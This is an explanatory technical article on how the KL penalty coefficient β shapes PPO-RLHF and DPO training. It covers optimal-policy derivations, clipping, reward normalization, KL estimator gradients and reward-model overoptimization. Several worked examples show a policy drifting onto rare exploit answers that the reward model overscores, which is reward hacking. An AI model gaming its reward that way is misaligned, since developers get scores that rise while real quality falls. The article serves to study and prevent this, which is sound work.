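# Effects of setting the KL penalty too low in PPO-RLHF and DPO

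## The KL penalty and what β controls

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better to train a language model to give answers that people would choose. Most versions also keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows as its answers become less like the starting model's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, multiplied by a coefficient β. The model hardly changes when β is large, but when β is very small, training can increase the reward almost without constraint, even where the reward is wrong.

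Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of several training stages that now follow pretraining, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check. Many other stabilizing techniques have been adopted and then dropped, but Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use the KL penalty.

### From comparisons to a reward

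The classical pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine model answers per prompt for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields a set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

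A second network, the reward model, learns from those pairs to give any answer a single score r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer. It rests on an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

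An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. This loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the human demonstrations scored 0 on average.

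The next stage is policy training. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. The policy writes answers to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference policy π_ref, is the baseline for measuring how far the policy drifts.

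### KL divergence

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), summed over all answers y

We can estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

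Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and after training, the policy gives each with probability 0.5. A contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 to the KL divergence and B contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80, so the policy's divergence from the reference is 0.51 nats. If the policy always answered B, the divergence would be ln 10 = 2.30 nats.

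The order of the two distributions matters because swapping them changes the KL divergence from 0.51 to 0.37. RLHF averages over the policy's own answers, so the penalty is large when the policy puts probability where the reference had almost none, and small when it stops giving answers the reference would have given. A policy that dropped half of the reference's answers (by probability) and kept the rest in proportion would have a KL divergence of only ln 2 = 0.69 nats from the reference.

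### The objective and its exact solution

Policy training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's answers. One way to read β is as a price, in reward points per nat. At β = 1, a one-point gain in average reward pays for one nat of drift. At β = 0.02, the InstructGPT value, it pays for 50.

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so PPO works from samples. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who trained GPT-2 this way at OpenAI, fold the penalty into the reward of each sampled answer:

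R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The log-ratio for a single answer can be positive or negative. In the example above, A has a log-ratio of −0.59 and receives a small bonus, while B has a log-ratio of 1.61 and is penalized. The policy gives each answer half the time, so the average is the same 0.51 nats. The penalty can also be split by token (the word pieces from which the model builds text), because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the form that PPO uses: each token receives a reward of −β · (log π(token) − log π_ref(token)), where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The last token also receives the reward-model score.

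For any reward function and any β above zero, the objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in full. Fix a prompt and write out the KL term, so that the objective is the policy's average of r − β · log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

log(π / π_ref) − r/β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator:

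log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))

That denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all answers. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it. The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x), with

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_opt.

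The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalizes. In the two-answer example, if B's reward is one point higher than A's, the probability of B rises from 0.10 under the reference to 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 0.5, and 0.9996 at β = 0.1. The optimal policy approaches the reference as β goes to infinity, and as β approaches zero it concentrates all probability on the highest-reward answer that has nonzero probability under the reference.

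Requiring that the reference give an answer nonzero probability rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability. Suppose the reference would produce an answer once in a billion tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above everything else. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000, and the answer stays rare, at around two in 100,000. At β = 0.02, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, and the optimal policy produces practically nothing else. The answer becomes common near β = 0.048, where the factor reaches a billion. The lower β is, the more improbable an answer can be under the reference and still dominate the optimal policy because of a given reward error.

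*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. A small β makes the evidence outweigh the prior, regardless of the evidence's quality. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates this equivalence with β written out, for agents that act over many steps.

The formula gives the optimum of the training objective, which real runs may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which could not happen if every run reached that optimum. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL.

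### How DPO inverts the formula

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the same solution and reads it backwards. If a reward determines an optimal policy, then a policy determines the reward for which it would be optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Z(x) term, being identical in both, cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of the policy and the reference alone. Putting the trained policy π in place of π_opt and fitting it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

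L = −E[log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, using two log-ratios for each pair, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly.

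The DPO loss has no explicit KL term, and β restrains the policy only indirectly, by scaling the log-ratios. To assign a 95% probability to a labeled preference, the policy needs an implicit-reward lead of about 2.94. That requires a gap of 29 nats between the two log-ratios when β = 0.1, and 294 nats when β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore requires a much larger change in the log-ratios to express the same preference, though this calculation doesn't show how far DPO moves the policy in practice.

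### What the penalty is for

The reward model is trained on a limited range of text, mostly answers from the fine-tuned model or similar models, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of Reddit summaries, therefore uses the KL term to keep the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The term also rewards variety, which deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

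The penalty also helps preserve qualities and skills that the reward doesn't measure. In one set of tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a passage, such as how positive it was, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty can similarly protect translation or coding skills, about which a reward trained on chat preferences may carry little information. However, the objective measures KL only on the training prompts, so no value of β directly protects skills that those prompts don't require.

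### Why "too low" has no fixed number

No single value of β marks the point where it becomes too low. A sensible working definition is that β is too low when the reward model's errors shape the final policy more than its accurate scores do, so that scores keep rising while real quality falls.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward r, because the two appear in the optimum only as the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1, while Ouyang and colleagues describe only shifting the mean, so a β from one project does not carry over to the other. Scale may matter less in practice than the algebra suggests, since Ivison and colleagues did not normalize their rewards and found PPO fairly robust to the differing output ranges of their reward models.

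The best β also depends on how reliable the reward model is, so a common default may be too high or too low. Ivison and colleagues got better results from a lower β with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, but not with smaller ones. They attributed this to better reward models being harder to exploit. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a default β of 0.05 for PPO and found that tuning it improved the gold score, which comes from a separate model that stands in for human judgement. Retraining the reward model as the policy changed improved the score further.

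The same β can restrain the policy differently in PPO and DPO. Both methods start from the same objective, and with an unscaled Bradley-Terry reward model and perfect optimization they would reach the same policy. In practice, PPO multiplies β by a log-ratio computed on the policy's own fresh answers and weighs the product against the reward model's score, which has its own scale. DPO has no separate reward score and computes its log-ratios on a fixed dataset. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes a rival algorithm, sets the coefficient to 0.05 for both methods on one summarization task, but this does not imply that the penalty restrains them equally.

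Published values nonetheless fall within a fairly narrow band.

| Work | Task | β in PPO | β in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | following instructions | 0.02 | – |
| Ivison and colleagues | general assistant | 0.05; 0.0325 with larger reward models | 0.01 |
| Rafailov and colleagues | sentiment, dialogue, summaries | – | 0.1; 0.5 for summaries |
| *REBEL* | summaries | 0.05 | 0.05 |

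These numbers come from trial and error. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers report choosing β ad hoc to reach a range of KL they considered reasonable, and using 0.02 for most runs. Ouyang and colleagues tested β against human ratings and found that quality was poor at 0 and at 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.01 worked best. So DPO ordinarily uses a β between 0.01 and 0.1, with exceptions on both sides.

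A β below the workable range is usually said to make the policy drift far from its reference, exploit errors in the reward model, and lose skills the reward never measured. The drift follows almost directly from the formula for the optimum, at least in a run long enough to approach it. Whether the drift also leads to exploitation and lost skills depends on how reward models fail and what the drift disrupts, neither of which the formula describes.

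## How far a PPO policy moves when β is small

For any β above zero, the formula for the optimal policy gives how far from the reference a fully trained policy would settle. A real PPO run may stop well short of that distance, and implementation details can make the penalty weaker than the stated β suggests.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is good, with probability 0.6 under the reference policy and a reward of 1. Answer B is ordinary, with probability 0.3999 and a reward of 0.5. Answer C is an exploit, a text that the reward model scores far above its real quality. Its probability is 0.0001 and its reward is 3. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalizing gives the optimal policy.

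| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference) | 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 71% | 29% | 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 0.7% | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 63% | 6% | 31% | 1.60 | 2.44 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 1% | 78% | 2.55 | 6.70 |
| 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 | nearly 100% | 3.00 | 9.21 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 moves probability from the ordinary answer to the good one, as a developer would want. At 0.25, C has almost a third of the probability, and at 0.1 it has practically all of it.

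A and C are equally likely when 0.6 · exp(1/β) = 0.0001 · exp(3/β), which means exp(2/β) = 6,000. The switching point is therefore 2/ln(6,000) = 0.23. In general,

β at the switch = (reward of C − reward of A) / ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(C))

The switching point is proportional to the reward gap but depends only logarithmically on how rare the exploit is. Making C a thousand times rarer lowers the switching point from 0.23 to 0.13, while halving the reward gap lowers it slightly more, to 0.115.

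The switch is also abrupt. The ratio of C to A goes from 1:9 at β = 0.31 to 9:1 at β = 0.18, so someone who tries β = 1 and then β = 0.1 will skip the whole transition.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a rare answer can get an inflated score. In its example, the preference data compare a good answer with one poor answer 1,000 times and with another poor answer only once. If the good answer loses that single comparison, which happens with probability 0.27, the reward model that best fits the data scores the second poor answer infinitely far above the good one, and no finite β can keep the optimal policy away from it. Real reward models give finite scores, but the example suggests that their largest errors may be on the kinds of text that labelers seldom compared.

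### How the optimum's KL depends on β

The KL of the optimal policy never falls as β falls. Substituting the optimal policy into the definition of KL gives

KL = E[r]/β − ln Z

where E[r] is the average reward under the optimal policy and Z is the normalizing sum. The derivative of ln Z with respect to 1/β is E[r]. When we differentiate the KL with respect to 1/β, the two E[r] terms therefore cancel and leave Var(r)/β, where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the optimal policy's own answers. Converting to a derivative in β multiplies this by −1/β²:

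dKL/dβ = −Var(r) / β³

A variance can't be negative, so lowering β never reduces the KL, but how fast the KL rises depends heavily on β. In the three-answer example, lowering β by 0.01 adds about 0.006 nats at β = 0.5, about 0.6 nats at β = 0.25, and about 0.0005 nats at β = 0.1. The KL rises fastest while the policy is split between A and C, whose rewards are far apart. Once nearly all the probability is on C, lowering β further barely changes the policy.

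As β approaches zero, the optimal policy's KL therefore approaches a finite ceiling, so "unbounded" is not quite the right word for the drift at β = 0. The ceiling is the negative logarithm of the top-scoring answers' total reference probability, which in the example is −ln(0.0001) = 9.2 nats.

The maximum KL is much higher for long text. Suppose the top-scoring answer has 200 tokens and the reference gives each of them a probability of one in five. A policy that always writes this answer has a KL of 200 × ln 5 = 322 nats. Even ordinary text can produce a KL this large, because almost any exact 200-token string is very improbable under the reference. Much of the distance comes from always giving the same answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself creates this "collapse pressure", and that the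 KL term only opposes it and needs careful tuning.

A run with β at exactly zero could exceed the ceiling. Its objective doesn't favor one top-scoring answer over another, so the policy may settle on the one that is least probable under the reference model.

### Drift during training

PPO approaches the optimum through many small updates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained GPT-3 models in the InstructGPT setting, mostly with no KL penalty, and measured how far the policy moved during training. Without the penalty, the KL from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run would roughly quadruple its KL.

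We would expect KL to grow quadratically with the number of updates if the reward keeps pushing the policy in much the same direction. For small changes, KL is roughly proportional to the squared distance that the model's parameters have moved, and that distance grows in proportion to the number of updates when the updates are aligned this way. If the updates went in random directions, they would partly cancel, and KL would grow only linearly.

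Gao and colleagues contrast this with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged initial policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. They calculate its KL as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and only about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Best-of-n always searches near the initial policy, whereas each PPO update starts where the previous one ended.

KL does not always grow quadratically for a whole run. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows the KL curve of a 7-billion-parameter model trained at β = 0 with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Over about a million sampled answers, the KL rose and then fluctuated, while the reward kept increasing. The reward came from a program that checked answers, so KL may behave differently with a learned reward model.

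When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the KL leveled off during training if the penalty was large enough, but was still rising when training ended if it was smaller. β determines where the policy would eventually settle, but a run with a small β may end before then, in which case its final KL depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps. If the quadratic approximation holds, halving the learning rate cuts the KL at a given step to about a quarter. A short pilot run can therefore miss problems that a very small β would cause in a longer run.

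Rare exploits add a further delay, because PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. With 64 answers per update, a policy that gives C at the reference rate would produce it about once every 156 updates. The delay may be shorter in a language model, because all prompts share the same parameters, so an exploit learned on one prompt can spread to others.

Ivison and colleagues found that, even with a KL penalty, going through the prompts more than once brought no improvement and occasionally made training collapse. Making several passes over each batch of sampled answers also destabilized training.

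### Why clipping does not limit total drift

PPO has a built-in restraint of its own, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, give the standard form. For each token, PPO maximizes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than the policy's average. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy, which generated the batch. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the value Ivison and colleagues used, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the objective.

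However, the current policy becomes the old policy when the next batch arrives, and the same token's probability can then rise by another 20%. If C were a single token with a probability of 0.0001, 47 such increases in a row would take it past 0.5, because 1.2⁴⁷ is about 5,300. None of those updates would exceed the clipping limit. Ivison and colleagues needed about 900 gradient steps for a full run, which leaves ample time for this to happen.

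The KL penalty, by contrast, compares the policy with a fixed reference, so its effect accumulates across updates. After those 47 increases, C has a log-ratio of about 8.6. At β = 0.3, the penalty subtracts 2.6 points from C's reward, more than its two-point lead over A. At β = 0.05, it subtracts only 0.43 points, so C keeps most of its lead.

Some versions of PPO, including one that Zheng and colleagues describe, replace clipping with a KL penalty that measures distance from the old policy. A training script can therefore contain a "KL penalty" that doesn't keep the model near its starting point.

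Even when β is small, PPO's clipping implicitly restrains the policy, which Gao and colleagues note makes the KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly if the implementation is well tuned. Zheng and colleagues compared several restraints while training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. Clipping the rewards or the advantages stabilized training for a while, but only a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output kept it stable for long. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, answers improved considerably while the KL stayed close to zero. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's earlier work, which used a coefficient of 0.001 and found no significant effect from the penalty.

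### When the effective β is smaller than the stated one

The reward r and β affect the optimal policy only through the ratio r/β, so scaling up the rewards weakens the penalty. Many implementations rescale rewards automatically. If the code divides reward-model scores by their standard deviation s before subtracting the penalty, the policy trains as if β were s × β in the original reward units. When s is 0.2, a stated β of 0.05 acts like 0.01. When s is above 1, normalization strengthens the penalty.

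The effective β can also change during a run. As the policy settles on similar, high-scoring answers, their scores vary less. If the code divides scores by a standard deviation that it keeps recalculating from recent answers, that divisor shrinks, and the penalty weakens relative to the reward even though β stays the same.

Such rescaling is common. Ivison and colleagues compared their PPO code with four other open implementations, and three of the five normalized the reward-model scores.

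Clipping the normalized rewards instead lowers the switching point. One setting that Zheng and colleagues tested limited the rewards to between −0.3 and 0.3, so no answer could outscore another by more than 0.6. For an exploit as rare as C, the switching point would then be at most 0.6/ln(6,000) = 0.07. However, very good answers can then get the same reward as merely good ones, so the policy no longer learns to prefer them.

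Normalizing advantages is usually harmless in classical PPO. The code computes the advantages from a reward that already includes the KL penalty, so dividing by their standard deviation scales the reward and the penalty equally. But GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group of answers and adds the KL penalty separately. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the effective β on that problem is 0.3 times the stated one. The effective β is lowest on problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

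### KL estimators that give the wrong gradient

A training program can also compute the KL correctly and still fail to penalize it. The program has to estimate KL from sampled answers. With u = π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) for a sampled answer y, the three common estimators are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The simplest estimator is k1, the log-ratio from the definition of KL. Its average is correct, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it varies a lot between samples and can be negative, although KL never is. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) recommends k2 as a good though biased alternative, then explains how to remove the bias while keeping the variance low, which gives k3. The extra term u − 1 averages to zero over the policy's answers, so k3 has the same average as k1. It is also never negative.

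In the two-answer example from the previous section (0.9 and 0.1 under the reference, 0.5 each under the policy), k1 and k3 both average 0.51 nats, which is the true KL, while k2 averages 0.73.

Training, however, uses the gradient of the KL (the direction in which to change the policy), and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy affects the average of an estimator k in two ways: it changes the value of k for each answer, and it changes how often the policy gives each answer. The full gradient has a term for each:

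∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π]

Classical PPO subtracts the KL estimate k from the reward and treats it as a constant, which produces only the term E[k · ∇log π]. GRPO and many newer implementations add k to the loss and differentiate it, which produces only E[∇k]. Whether the missing term matters depends on the estimator.

Tang and Munos (2025) worked out what each estimator does when used in the loss, in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to estimators used in the reward, in *A Comedy of Estimators*, and trained models with four of the combinations of estimator and placement. The table applies their formulas to the two-answer example. Its gradients are with respect to the log-odds of B, and a positive number means the penalty pushes B's probability down, toward the reference.

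| Estimator and position | Gradient when B has 50% | Gradient when B has 99% | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.55 (correct) | 0.07 (correct) | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.55 (correct) | 0.07 (correct) | not tested |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.89 | stable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.15 | −0.82 | collapse |

When the k1 estimate of the KL divergence is used as a loss term, its gradient is ∇log π. Averaged over the policy's answers, this equals the gradient of their total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The effective β is therefore zero whatever value the developer sets, and the term only adds noise. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, a policy trained with this term alone drifted further from its target. When Shah and colleagues used the term to train language models on mathematics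 problems, some runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs with no KL penalty.

Putting k3 in the loss is the standard choice in GRPO. Tang and Munos show that its gradient is that of the KL in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference's answers instead of the policy's. The restraint on the policy comes entirely from the extra term u − 1. Multiplying that term by any constant λ leaves the estimate of the KL correct on average but multiplies the strength of the penalty by λ.

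The opposite KL heavily penalizes a policy that stops giving answers the reference often gives, but it does little to prevent the policy from giving answers the reference almost never gives. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under this penalty as β · π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the exploit C gets 77% of the probability, compared with 0.7% under the intended penalty. C gets a substantial share at any β below about 2.2, roughly ten times the switching point of 0.23. At β = 0.1, however, A and B together keep about 5%, while the intended penalty would leave them almost nothing.

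This calculation treats each answer as a single unit and assumes perfect optimization, so it shows how much the two penalties can differ but doesn't predict what a typical run will do. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems at β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each level of KL. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large KL, the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. The error therefore matters most when the policy is already far from the reference, and a small β tends to let the policy move that far.

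When k3 is in the reward, the gradient equals the correct gradient minus the gradient of the opposite KL, so it can point the wrong way. In the table, the reference prefers A, but the policy gives B 99% of the time. Because k3 is never negative, A receives a penalty whenever the policy samples it, and that penalty is about 60 times as large as B's. This drives the policy even further from the reference. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

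When k2 is used in the loss, its gradient is correct for whole answers, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses this fact to combine the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. But Tang and Munos explain that when a program applies the estimator token by token, the gradient ignores how each token affects the KL of later tokens. An opening phrase that is ordinary under the reference but leads to very unusual text would then receive only a small part of the penalty. Classical PPO avoids this by adding up the penalties on later tokens when it evaluates an earlier one.

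Shah and colleagues got the best results from k1 in the reward, the classical PPO arrangement. At β = 0.05, its average relative gains over k3 in the loss were 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain with Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The runs used rewards from an answer checker, so they don't show which penalties best prevent a policy from exploiting a learned reward model.

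These results assume that the policy being trained also generated the samples. Large training systems often use answers from a version several updates old, and then none of the four combinations that Shah and colleagues tested gives the correct gradient. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* documentation warns that on such samples k3 no longer estimates the KL in either direction, so the logged KL can also be misleading. Even so, a small penalty (β = 0.005) stabilized runs on old samples that were unstable without one, both with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

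## How reward-model score and real quality come apart

Training is meant to change the policy, and the reward model usually scores the early changes correctly, so a policy that has moved far from its reference may well be better than it. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward (the score that training optimizes) keeps rising while the gold reward (a better measure of quality, such as human judgement) falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

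### Random error

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus random noise that has nothing to do with quality. A high score can then come from a good answer or from lucky noise, and anyone who selects the highest scores gets some of both. Gao and colleagues give the split for normally distributed quality and noise:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

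If real quality and the reward model's error both have variance 1, an answer that scores 3 points above average is, on average, only 1.5 points better than average. Scoring the answer again doesn't reduce the error, because a trained reward model gives the same text the same score every time.

Lowering β widens this gap but does not reduce quality. With normal distributions, the optimal policy raises average quality by Var(quality)/β and average noise by Var(noise)/β, at a KL of (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) / (2β²). With both variances at 1 again, β = 1 gives a score gain of 2 and a quality gain of 1, at a KL of 1 nat. Halving β gives a score gain of 4 and a quality gain of 2, at a KL of 4 nats. The score gain is always twice the quality gain, but quality keeps rising as β falls, so under these assumptions no β is too low.

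Gao and colleagues also conclude from the formula that gold reward would always rise with proxy reward if well-behaved noise were the only problem. In their experiments, gold reward eventually fell, so there must be another problem.

### Systematic error on unfamiliar text

The most likely cause of the divergence is that reward models learn rules that hold for their training data but fail elsewhere. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy can then produce answers so long that the rule no longer holds.

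Suppose an answer's true quality is L − L²/8, where L is its length in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and suppose lengths under the reference are normally distributed. Quality rises until L = 4 and then falls. Only about one in 30,000 of the reference's answers has L above 4, so the longer answer is better in practically every comparison that labelers see. A reward model that gives each answer the score L would rank nearly all of these pairs correctly.

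| β | KL from reference (nats) | Average score | Change in average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | +1.50 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | +2.00 |
| 0.125 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | −2.50 |

Lowering β improves the policy until β reaches 0.25. At β = 0.125 the whole gain is gone, and at 0.1 the policy is worse than the initial policy, although its reward-model score is the highest in the table. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons would not have predicted this, because those comparisons come from the same range of lengths as the training data.

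The same trade-off appears without any policy training. *Soft* best-of-n sampling draws n answers and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound on this method's true reward that has two opposing terms. Favoring high scores more strongly raises the true reward attainable in principle, but it also increases the loss from the proxy's errors, so an intermediate strength is best for each n.

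### The overoptimization curve

Measuring the decline takes many quality judgements, and human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, treated its scores as the gold reward, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Gold reward is in units of its standard deviation, with the initial policy at 0.

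In every case the gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, two simple formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how fast the reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar text. The length example above has the first form, with a = √2 and b = 1/4.

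Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying various shapes rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Among 100 answers, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Among 30,000, the top answer was a sentence about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

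To find where the gold reward peaks in reinforcement learning, set the derivative of d(a − b · log d) to zero:

a − b · log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

At that point the gold reward equals b · d. For example, if a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 when d = exp(1.5) = 4.5, which is a KL of 20 nats. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b) = 12.2, or 148 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than the initial one.

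The ratio between those two KL values is always e², or about 7.4. The shape of the curve relative to its peak doesn't depend on a or b either. If s is the policy's d divided by the d at the peak, the policy keeps a share s(1 − log s) of the best possible gain. A policy with twice the ideal KL loses only 8% of that gain, and one with half the ideal KL loses 5%, so there's no need to hit the peak precisely.

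The tolerance for errors in β is smaller than for errors in KL. With normally distributed scores, the optimal policy's d is proportional to 1/β, so halving β quadruples the KL. On the fitted curve, a β at half its best value loses 39% of the gain, and one at a third of it leaves the policy worse than before training. A β at twice its best value loses 15%. These figures assume that the run is long enough to reach its optimum, which many are not, but they suggest that setting β too low does more harm than setting it too high.

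### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the proxy's size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in b matter a lot because b is in the exponent. In the illustration, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 0.90 to 1.55. A β that is much too low for one reward model can therefore suit a better one.

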